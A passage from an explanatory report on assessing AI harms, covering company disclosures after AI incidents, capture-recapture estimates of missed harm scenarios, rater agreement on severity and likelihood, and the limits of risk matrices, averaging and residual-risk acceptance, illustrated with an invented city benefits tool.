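If incidents make harms foreseeable, companies should recognise more kinds of harm after an incident than before. In the study described earlier, Allmendinger and colleagues tested for one visible sign of this in company filings. They matched incidents to 18,229 filings by 328 companies, using the 24 risk types in the MIT repository. The table sorts the 1,901 incidents by what the company disclosed beforehand and in its next filing.

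| | Risk type disclosed after the incident | Risk type not disclosed after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not disclosed before the incident | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies seldom added a risk type to their disclosures after an incident. Of the 1,049 incidents whose type they had not disclosed beforehand, only 9% led them to disclose it next time. When they had already mentioned the risk, they usually left the passage unchanged or reworded it without adding anything about that risk. Only 1% of all incidents led to a revision that referred to the particular product, technology or harm.

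Coverage has improved for some harms. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share hardly changed for harms to social systems, such as disinformation, where it was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since. This explains much of the contrast reported earlier, in which filings covered 67% of system failures and 2% of social system harms. The researchers also checked whether companies disclose too few risk types to cover everything. When they shuffled the risk types at random among each company's incidents, 29% of social system harms matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 1% in the real data.

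Filings show what companies tell investors, not what their internal assessments contain. The 950 undisclosed cases could include harms that nobody in the company had thought of and harms that it knew about but left out, perhaps because it concluded that they would not matter to shareholders. The study cannot distinguish them. A company may also publish a general warning about AI without having assessed anything. The study excludes companies that do not file with the US securities regulator. One of these, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

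In 245 of 383 disclosed incidents in which an AI system failed or fell short, companies named only themselves as the victim in the relevant passages of their filings. A team that uses such filings to find foreseeable harms will learn more about lawsuits against companies than about harm to the people who might sue.

### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

Software engineers have a similar problem when they inspect a document for defects and want to know how many remain. Since 1992 they have used capture-recapture, a method from biology, as Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) recount in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the population. In a software inspection, the two catches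 are two inspectors' lists of defects.

Suppose two teams assess the invented benefits tool without talking to each other. One lists 12 harm scenarios and the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, so together they have found 16. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, the total is 12 divided by 0.6, or 20, and both teams missed about 4.

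Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give the general formula:

estimated total = (number on the first list × number on the second list) ÷ number on both lists

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that each team is equally likely to find any of the scenarios. Neither assumption is realistic for harms. Suppose that 30 scenarios exist and that 10 of them concern eligible people who never apply. Both teams consist of city staff, who never meet these people, so neither team can find any of the 10. Their lists of 12 and 10 scenarios, with 6 in common, still give an estimate of 20, which covers only the scenarios they could find. The true number of unseen scenarios is 14, not 4, and the teams could not detect the error from their lists.

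A milder version of the problem arises when some harms are more obvious than others. Both teams find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial.

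The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how this happens in ecology, where errors in reading an animal's genes make one animal look like two. Similarly, two teams might describe the same chain of events differently, one as "rent arrears" and the other as "risk of eviction". If the invented city overlooked two of the six matches for this reason, the estimate would rise from 20 to 30. Teams that deliberately search in different places, for instance one in the software and one among applicants, will also have little overlap, which raises the estimate even if few scenarios are missing.

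The car study by Sulaman and colleagues, described in the previous section, provides real lists for a rough test of the formula. With 21 hazards from FMEA, 22 from STPA and 13 on both lists, the formula gives a total of about 36. The two lists contain 30 different hazards, so five or six would still be missing. The estimate could not account for human errors, if there were any, because neither list contained one.

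Software researchers can check their estimates against the defects that are eventually found. Briand and colleagues did this with NASA documents whose defects had all come to light in later stages of development, and found that capture-recapture was occasionally wrong by a very large margin. An estimate of missing harms can't be checked this way, because some harms may never become visible. The estimate also ignores severity, so the four missing scenarios could be minor inconveniences or the most serious harms.

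A team can still use the estimate as a reason to keep searching. If two separate lists have little in common, the search is probably far from finished. A lot of overlap can mean either that the lists are nearly complete or that the teams are too alike, and a third list from different people can help to decide which. Suppose the invented city asks the advice centre, which names eight scenarios, five of them new. The city then knows of at least 21 scenarios, more than the total estimated from the two teams' lists.

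## Rating severity and likelihood

To decide which of dozens of harm scenarios to address first, a team usually starts by rating how severe and how likely each harm is. These ratings can be less reliable than they look. When researchers have asked several people to rate the same harms separately, the raters have sometimes agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

### What makes a harm severe

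The usual components of severity come from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, whose commentary names "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it reaches, and irremediable character is how hard it is to restore those people to a position as good as before. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, traces the rights assessment in the EU AI Act to the same Principles.

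A harm can rate high on one component of severity and low on another. In the invented city, a letter with the wrong office hours might reach all 20,000 applicants, but a second letter would correct it. Evictions might affect only a few households a year, but paying them the missing money later would not give them back their homes. The Principles advise a company that cannot deal with everything at once to start with the most severe harms and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. A team can't follow this advice if it records only that a harm is "serious", so it should note each component separately.

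The team also has to decide where a scenario ends before rating it. The invented shift worker falls into rent arrears, which could lead to eviction. Suppose wrongful checks put 120 applicants with irregular earnings into arrears each year, and six of them lose their homes. If the team combines the severity of eviction with the likelihood of arrears, it exaggerates the risk twentyfold, so it needs to rate arrears and eviction as separate entries.

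### Likelihood needs a denominator

The 120 cases a year, an invented figure, can seem rare or routine depending on what the team divides them by. The table assumes that everyone applies once a year.

| Denominator | Likelihood of arrears after a wrongful check |
|---|---|
| Each of the 20,000 applications | 0.6% |
| Each of the 2,000 applicants with irregular earnings | 6% |
| Each of the 300 wrongful checks on that group | 40% |
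| One year of use | About 120 cases |

*Threshold assessment*, part of the Australian government's guidance on AI, lists five likelihood ratings: rare, unlikely, possible, likely and almost certain. One official might call the arrears "rare" because they follow 0.6% of applications, while another might call them "almost certain" because they happen every year. The guidance also asks officials to explain each rating in no more than 200 words, and a reader could use the explanation to tell whether the official was rating likelihood per application or per year.

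A rate per use makes it easy to compare two tools, but it hides growth in the total harm. If the city doubled the number of applications it ranked, the rate could stay at 0.6% while the number of households in arrears doubled. A rate per person shows who bears the risk, but it needs a period, because a 6% risk each year becomes about 27% over five years if each year is independent. In practice the tool might flag the same people every year, so fewer people would be harmed, but some would be harmed repeatedly. The clearest entry gives the number of cases and the group exposed, such as 120 a year among 2,000 applicants with irregular earnings.

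### The European Commission note

Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, wrote the May 2026 note for the European Commission's research directorate. It advises researchers applying for EU funding for projects that use AI, but it is not official EU guidance. He had already set out the elements of a template in a journal article, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

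*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method in which the assessor identifies the rights that the system could affect and considers four things for each: how likely harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be, and how much effort it would take to repair. The assessor then gives each right its own level: low, medium, high or very high. The method uses no numeric scores and does not average the levels of different rights.

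Rating each right separately is partly a response to data protection impact assessments. These should also consider rights other than data protection, but the note finds that they pay them little attention in practice. The method also matters beyond research, because from 2 December 2027 the AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

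In the invented city, the rent-arrears scenario mainly concerns the right to social assistance. The city would rate non-discrimination separately, because applicants with irregular earnings are wrongly checked at a much higher rate than everyone else. Two careful raters could still give different ratings for social assistance alone.

| Component | A finance officer's rating | A debt adviser's rating |
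|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Medium: 6% of applicants with irregular earnings fall into arrears | Very high: it will happen about 120 times a year |
| Reach | Low: 120 of 20,000 applicants | High: 2,000 applicants are at risk, and their children with them |
| Gravity | Medium: the household owes up to six weeks' rent | Very high: arrears can end in eviction |
| Effort to remedy | Low: the city pays the missing money after the check | High: the money comes too late to repair relations with the landlord |

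The finance officer might give an overall rating of medium and the adviser very high, although neither has misread the scenario. They could resolve much of the disagreement by choosing a denominator, agreeing whether reach means people harmed or people at risk, and rating eviction separately. They could also find out how landlords treat tenants who pay six weeks late. They might still disagree about how bad it is to spend six weeks in debt and afraid of losing a home.

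### A Catalan tool and a numeric scale

On 7 October 2026 Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, released free software for rights assessments. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), the user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect and makes four risk ratings for each. The program then scores each right on a four-level scale. After the user enters safeguards, it recalculates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with them in place.

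The second calculation shows which part of the risk a safeguard changes. In the invented city, continuing payments during checks would lower the likelihood of arrears, while removing the income signal would lower the likelihood of a wrongful check.

Mantelero led the work on both the Catalan tool and the Commission note, so their similarity isn't independent evidence that the method works. APDCAT's *Model RIA* reports that his group applied the Catalan model to four real cases, which shows that organisations can use it, but not that different assessors would reach the same ratings. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

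The American think tank SCSP uses numbers instead, in a framework that helps regulators identify AI uses with significant harms or benefits. Each kind of harm gets a score from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with written descriptions of those two scores. For example, the group of harms that includes discrimination in social benefits scores 5 if nobody has dealt with bias at any stage or the system is known to be biased, and 1 if the developers have adequately dealt with bias.

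These anchors describe how careful the developers were instead of how bad the harm is, and using numbers makes the scale look more precise than words would without fixing that problem. The hypothetical tool could score a 1 because its provider was thorough, yet a family it wrongly flagged would still lose six weeks' payments. Assessors also can't use the score to measure how much a safeguard helps, because the safeguards are already part of it.

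### Measuring agreement between raters

Two raters often agree by chance. Suppose two officials rate the same 100 scenarios, and each calls 10 severe and 90 mild. If each chose their 10 at random, they would still agree on about 82 scenarios, mostly because both had said "mild". If they agree on 84, they have done only slightly better than chance, and they have agreed on just two severe scenarios.

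Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two officials, kappa is 0.02 divided by 0.18, or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for ratings on a scale. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between raters or error. An ICC of 0.27 means about 27% of the variation reflects real differences. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent. The ICC also depends partly on how much the scenarios differ. If they are all about equally severe, it will be low even if the raters never differ by more than one level.

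### How well raters agree in practice

Wang and colleagues report that agreement among the seven raters in the Farsight trial was close to chance, with average kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Participants had written their lists in a few minutes, and a rater reading a brief entry has to imagine who is affected and what happens next.

Psychiatrists did little better with a detailed scale. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems, without knowing which of four language models had written each answer. They practised together for 90 minutes, then used eight five-point scales with a written description of each point. The ICCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, with 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and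 0.16 for its likelihood.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that experts disagreed most over suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal. Ratings differed from their average by about 0.60 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers that might punish behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though answers that might reinforce hallucinations were marginally more disputed than those about suicide. The differences between topics are modest, but the experts clearly did not agree more when the stakes were higher.

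The psychiatrists' ratings of severity and likelihood were also highly correlated (0.91). Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters relied on an overall impression of risk. A team that asks for two ratings may therefore get the same judgement twice. In the invented city, an official alarmed by the idea of eviction might rate it as both severe and likely without checking how often it happens. To avoid this, one group could estimate likelihood from records while another rates severity.

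Physicians agreed far more closely in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of medical advice from AI. Three physicians independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug, across 100 patient cases. The nine-point scale combined whether a doctor should take the action with how much harm the wrong choice would do. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 meant that taking it could, and the middle of the scale meant that the right choice was uncertain.

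In 84% of the sets of ratings for clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, all three physicians gave the same score, or two did and the third was one point away.

The 84% isn't comparable to a kappa of 0.09 or an ICC of 0.19, because it doesn't correct for chance and it counts near misses as agreement. Suppose three physicians agree that an action is appropriate but choose between 7, 8 and 9 at random. Their ratings would be perfectly or near-perfectly concordant in 15 of the 27 possible combinations, or 56%. The actual physicians did better than that, but much of their agreement may be about what to do rather than how severe the harm would be. Wu and colleagues call judgements of severe harm "inherently noisy". They counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise lowered it by one level. The kappa of 0.78 they report between physicians measures agreement on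 whether an AI's answer contained a particular action, not on how harmful the action was.

Some of the gap is probably real. The physicians judged specific actions for a described patient, often with medical guidelines to draw on, and the actions ranged from essential to dangerous. The psychiatrists judged whole answers to someone they knew almost nothing about. Clear anchors probably help, but they can't fully explain the gap, because the psychiatrists had detailed anchors too.

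The same raters can agree closely on one question and poorly on another. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters read the same conversations between chatbots and a user with growing delusions. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.82 on the stage the chatbot had reached in recognising the problem, but only 0.28 on how it explained the condition (psychoeducation). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, reports acceptable agreement among its researchers on the category of harm but only moderate agreement on which incidents to mark as worst cases. A team can probably expect more agreement on what happened to someone than on how bad it was.

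### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi study is designed to reduce disagreement without letting the most senior or confident person dominate. Experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risk types they knew about, out of the 24 in the MIT repository.

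Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels to show how likely they thought each outcome was over the next five years. An expert could say that a risk would probably do minor harm but had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The levels had anchors for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
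| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
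| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices without further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they worried details would steer the answers, so experts may have imagined different policies.

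Under business as usual, dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. Concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44, so the order of the top five means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk. The experts still gave five risks, including environmental harm as well as unemployment and inequality, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and they gave all 24 at least 5%.

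These figures are beliefs, not observed frequencies. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a risk often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than experienced forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The published severity results compare the two scenarios, not the three rounds, so they don't show whether reading one another's reasons brought the experts closer together. At the end, the experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

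A loss of $50 billion falls between the anchors for "severe" and "catastrophic" because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot without extending the level below it. They also admit that the harms anchoring the same level may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule over the world, for example, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

This scale is unsuitable for a local team. Six weeks of benefits for one household would almost certainly come to less than $10,000, so the invented shift worker's loss would count as negligible, even though she could lose her home because of it. The scale works for comparing global risks, but a city needs anchors that describe what happens to a household, such as "misses one bill", "falls into debt that takes a year to repay" or "loses the home".

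### Averaging disagreement or recording it

People who treat disagreement as error have good reasons. Raters misread entries, get tired or are stricter than their colleagues. If their mistakes are independent, an average will be more reliable than one person's rating. In Jafari and colleagues' study, averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raises the ICC for severity from 0.19 to 0.41. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, it would take about 14 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, assuming the additional ones differed in the same way.

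Few teams can find 14 experts, so on this view it is better to prevent mistakes. The team can write anchors with local examples, fix the denominator and end point of each scenario, and have everyone practise on the same few entries. Raters should score independently before any discussion so that the first speaker doesn't influence the rest. The median is often safer than the mean because one very strict rater moves it less. In the delusions study, for example, one of the four raters gave consistently higher scores for the chatbot's recognition of the problem, and taking the median limited the effect of those scores.

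Jafari and colleagues think that averaging can erase legitimate differences of professional judgement. One psychiatrist asked first whether a chatbot's answer could hurt someone. Another asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and a third paid most attention to culture and context. The third gave high marks for "boundaries" only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, so 92% of the answers got a 2 out of 5. The first was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. An average of 3 would match neither standard. More practice might produce agreement, but perhaps only because one psychiatrist had abandoned their own standard.

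The study supports this view most strongly on boundaries, where the raters could explain exactly what they disagreed about, and less strongly on harm. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Jafari and colleagues interpret the third psychiatrist's high harm scores as a sign of strictness, but they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would make those scores lenient. One psychiatrist also explained that raters might be imagining different users. Disagreement of that kind comes from missing information rather than different values, and a full harm scenario would help to reduce it by describing the person affected.

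Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction. They regard disagreement over who is vulnerable to a risk as largely a matter of fact, which better evidence could settle, and disagreement over who is responsible as largely a matter of values. Disagreement over a severity rating can involve both facts and values, and a team can often separate them by asking each rater what evidence would change their rating. If the finance officer in the invented city would move from medium to high on learning that landlords evict one in five tenants in arrears, the city should look at eviction records. If the officer and the adviser accept the same figures and still disagree, averaging their ratings again won't resolve the disagreement.

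For such disagreements, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking raters to state their approach before they begin and linking each rating to that approach. They also suggest treating wide disagreement as a reason for caution or closer human review. The invented city could record "medium" from the finance officer and "high" from the debt adviser, with a sentence from each, and send the scenario to whoever has the authority to change the six-week rule. It should also include ratings from applicants, because otherwise the professionals alone decide how bad the harm is. This may increase disagreement, as Jafari and colleagues expect would happen if patients and carers joined a panel like theirs.

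Even if the city records every view, it still has to act, and a manager could pick the most convenient rating. A fixed rule would prevent this, but any rule favours somebody. Taking the highest rating protects people whose harm others underestimate, but it lets one anxious rater push every scenario to the top of the list. Wu and colleagues required unanimity before calling a harm severe, which guards against false alarms but lets one sceptic lower the rating. The city should therefore choose and publish its rule before anyone sees the ratings.

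## Combining the ratings and deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Once the invented city has rated the severity and likelihood of each harm scenario, it has to decide which scenarios to deal with first and whether to use the tool at all. Many organisations combine the two ratings into a colour or a single number. This is quick, but it can rank harms in the wrong order, and it does not settle who is entitled to accept a risk that falls on somebody else.

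### Risk matrices and risk priority numbers

A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of severity and likelihood. A small one might look like this:

| | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | High |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium |

The city might rate eviction as severe but unlikely, and a letter with the wrong office hours as minor but likely. Both would get medium priority, although most people would want the city to address the risk of eviction first.

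Teams that use FMEA often rank failures by their risk priority number instead:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

Teams usually score severity, occurrence and detectability from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. A high detectability score means that the existing controls would probably miss the failure. For the out-of-date income record, the city's team might choose 7 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 9 for detectability, because the official sees only the rank. The product is 252. Showing the record's date on the official's screen might cut detectability to 3 and the product to 84. This lower product reflects an improvement, because one score fell and the others stayed the same. The product is less reliable for comparing different failures. A failure that ends in eviction could score 10, 2 and 4, which gives 80, lower than the product for the out-of-date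 record even after the fix.

The scores are hard to combine because they are ranks. A team could rate two harms on scales from 1 to 5, then replace those numbers with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 without changing their order.

| | Severity | Likelihood | Product of the ranks | Product after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Harm B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 × 10 = 30 |

Both sets of labels put the levels in the same order, and the ratings contain only that order. Yet harm B comes first with one set and harm A with the other. To know which is right, the team would have to know how much greater each level is than the one below. If each level is about three times the one below, as in the second set, the team should add the ranks instead of multiplying them, which gives 6 for A and 5 for B. The order of two harms stays the same whatever the labels only when one harm rates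 at least as high as the other on both scales.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of risk matrices. According to a summary by Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends their use, a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (Cox gives less than 10% as an example), partly because very different risks can share a cell. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. An organisation that spends money according to the categories will therefore often spend it on the wrong risks.

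Errors in a risk matrix are worst when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common. For example, a matrix with two levels each for likelihood and loss, divided at 50% and $500, gives low priority to a harm that is low on both and medium priority to a harm that is high on only one.

| Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $350 | $140 | Low |
| 65% | $100 | $65 | Medium |
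| 10% | $650 | $65 | Medium |

The harm with the largest expected loss gets the lowest priority. Ranking the harms at random would be more accurate, since it would get about half of these comparisons right. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is common, because many projects have both frequent small problems and rare large ones.

Cox also considered whether a matrix can meet a modest requirement, that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. It can do so only if no top-priority cell shares an edge with a bottom-priority cell, so the matrix needs at least three priority levels. The three-by-three matrix above meets that condition, but a team can still confuse neighbouring priorities.

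Talbot concedes most of this and adds that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a later reply, Talbot objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor example. Better definitions would reduce disagreement about which cell a harm belongs in but would not fix the arithmetic.

A stronger defence is that a matrix is used to sort work rather than measure risk. The invented city could send high-priority scenarios to the director this week, medium ones to the project team this month, and low ones to a yearly review. It then doesn't matter whether one high-priority scenario is slightly worse than another. The defence fails if the city uses the colours to divide a budget, or adds them up to show that the tool has become safer. It also fails if a severe harm is rated low and nobody looks at it for a year. To prevent that, the city can have someone read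 every severe scenario, whatever its colour.

### Averaging harms to different rights

The European Commission note described in the previous section has assessors rate each right separately and rules out averaging. Supporters of this rule can argue from three premises:

1. Each right protects a different interest, and every person holds each right separately.
2. A low risk to one right does not make up for harm to another. Careful handling of an applicant's data does not pay her rent.
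3. An average treats the low risk as if it did make up for the harm.

An average can therefore hide a serious violation. Suppose the city counts low as 1 and very high as 4, and the tool poses a very high risk to the right to social assistance and a low risk to three other rights. The average is 1.75, just under medium. If the city adds four more rights at low risk, the average falls to about 1.4, although the applicant's right to social assistance is still at very high risk.

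An assessor can accept this argument against combining scores for different rights and still use numbers. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* presents a method, FRIAct, that calculates numerical scores and reports each right separately. Mantelero, who wrote the Commission note, prefers descriptive levels to numbers. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, he says such levels are typical in the field of fundamental rights. He chose four levels because assessors given three or five tend to pick the middle one.

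The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is most convincing when different people gain and lose, because protecting one applicant's privacy does not compensate another for an eviction. The premise is weaker when the same person gains and loses. For example, a shift worker might gladly show the city her bank statements if that kept her payments coming.

The rule is hardest to apply when every design harms some right. Suppose the city has four options and rates three rights for each.

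| Option | Social assistance | Privacy | Non-discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool and stop payment during checks | Very high | Low | High |
| Keep paying, but let the tool read every applicant's bank transactions | Low | Very high | Medium |
| Keep paying, choose 1,000 applicants by lot and visit their homes | Low | High | Low |
| Stop checking for fraud, so that some honest people lose their claims to fraudsters using their names | High | Low | Low |

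The city can reject two options without averaging the ratings. Ending all checks is at least as good for every right as using the tool with stopped payments, and home visits chosen by lot are at least as good for every right as reading everyone's bank transactions. The two remaining options, home visits and ending all checks, each have one high risk, and the city can't tell from the separate ratings which is better.

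People who weigh benefits against harms reply that the city has to compare these two anyway, since doing nothing is also an option. They would ask how many honest people lose their claims to identity fraud, how intrusive a home visit is, and what the city could do with the money it recovers. They have a point. European courts also weigh rights against one another when they decide whether an interference is proportionate. The no-averaging rule works well for recording harms, because the city must then state which right it is sacrificing and for whose benefit, but the city still has to make the choice.

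If the city simply minimises expected harm when it weighs the options, it ignores how that harm is distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so minimising expected deaths means choosing the 90% risk to one person. By the same reasoning, the tool's 600 wrongful checks are better than the clerks' 800, even though half of the 600 fall on the tenth of applicants who have irregular earnings.

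### Thresholds, worst outcomes and ranges

A city that distrusts both matrices and averages can decide in other ways, which need different amounts of data.

A veto threshold is a limit that the city sets in advance and will not relax, whatever the system's benefits. For example, the city might refuse to use a system that leads to more than two evictions a year. To apply the limit, the city needs a clear definition of the harm and enough evidence to know whether the system exceeds it. An estimate of five to fifteen evictions a year is precise enough for a veto, because the whole range is above two.

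The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a problem with probability thresholds. Stealing a penny violates someone's rights however small the loss, so it is hard to explain why a small enough chance of a larger harm should violate no rights. Any limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but so are speed limits, and they still constrain drivers. The city can at least choose its limit before it knows which systems would pass.

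Ranking by the worst outcome means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. John Rawls used this rule, called maximin, in his theory of justice, where people choose a social order without knowing how likely they are to end up in any position in it. The city would need a fairly complete list of outcomes in order of severity but no likelihoods, which suits a new system with no track record. However, the rule gives a one-in-a-million disaster the same weight as a weekly one. And if almost any way of running a benefits office could conceivably end in an eviction, the rule ranks all the options equally.

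A probability model keeps likelihood in the assessment and represents the uncertainty about it. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ranks with ranges of real quantities and probability distributions. The previous section's estimate of six evictions a year depends on three figures that the city would know only roughly.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
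|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful checks on the group | 250 | 300 | 350 |
| Share who fall into arrears | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of those who lose their homes | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Evictions a year | 1.5 | 6 | 17.5 |

The extremes are unlikely, because all three quantities would have to be low or high together. A computer can draw a value from each range thousands of times and count how often the total exceeds the limit of two evictions. More evidence would help most on the share who lose their homes, which varies fivefold between its low and high values in the table, while the other two quantities vary less than twofold. The city should therefore look at eviction records before it spends money on measuring the tool's error rate more precisely.

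This method needs the most data: past checks, follow-up with households, and court or housing records. Hansson distinguishes between failure rates based on long experience with a component and experts' estimates for a new one, which need continual updating. If a team fills the ranges with guesses, the results will look more scientific than they are. Some harms, such as being afraid of the post every morning, may have no sensible unit. The city could reasonably use a model for evictions, where records exist, and a threshold or a ranking by worst outcome for harms it cannot count.

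### Residual risk and the right to accept it

Accepting a residual risk means going ahead with a system despite the risk that remains after its safeguards are in place. Suppose the city cuts checks from six weeks to two and expects cases of arrears to fall from 120 a year to 30. Somebody then has to decide whether 30 is acceptable or the city should do more.

Teams can easily underestimate residual risk by treating safeguards as independent when they could fail together. Hansson gives the example of three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion only if the failures are independent, and a single fire could destroy all of them. In the invented city, an automatic alert might miss 10% of the files in which an applicant's payslips have arrived, and a supervisor's weekly review might miss another 10%. Together they would miss 1%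 if their errors were unrelated, but one fault could disable both if they rely on the same case-tracking system.

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard where they can, because a hazard that remains can cause harm in a way nobody anticipated. For example, paying applicants during checks would remove the gap in income, whereas faster checks would only shorten it.

Accepting the remaining risk is harder to justify when someone else bears it. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, uses the same three roles as Douglas and colleagues (deciding on a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it) and looks for ethically problematic combinations. The invented city has such a combination, since it decides and benefits while the applicants are exposed and have no say in the decision.

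Hansson argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that can be outweighed. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive in a town where other people live. Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't work either, because any resident could veto every driver. He suggests that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each gets to use the roads in return.

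Benefit applicants are not in that position, because they cannot impose a similar risk on the officials who can stop their payments for six weeks. The city could answer that fraud checks protect the fund that pays honest applicants. That might justify some checks, but not stopping payment if the city could check people while paying them. It also does little to justify the burden on people with irregular earnings, who receive half the wrongful checks. The city would have a better case if it offered hardship payments, limited how long checks last and corrected the tool's higher error rate for this group.

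"Equitable" and "to that person's advantage" are open to dispute, and a self-interested organisation could claim to meet both conditions. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to determine which risks are compatible with people's rights have produced only sketches. Still, Hansson's condition requires the city to show that the applicants who bear the harm get enough of the benefit, even if the total benefit is larger than the total harm.

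The person who accepts the residual risk should have the authority to change the six-week rule, and their bonus or promotion should not depend on the tool's launch. Applicants on a panel that can send a decision back would have some of the control they otherwise lack.

### Organisations that assess themselves

The organisation that builds or buys a system usually also rates its risks, and it has reasons to rate them leniently. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst argues that companies reinterpret legal requirements in terms of efficiency and profit, often without intending to evade them. Selbst draws on research from other fields, in which employers talk about diversity more readily than discrimination because the business case is easier to make, and companies take data security more seriously than customers' privacy because a breach costs them money. Vague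 rules make such reinterpretation easier, since a company can set up an ethics office or a checklist and count that as compliance.

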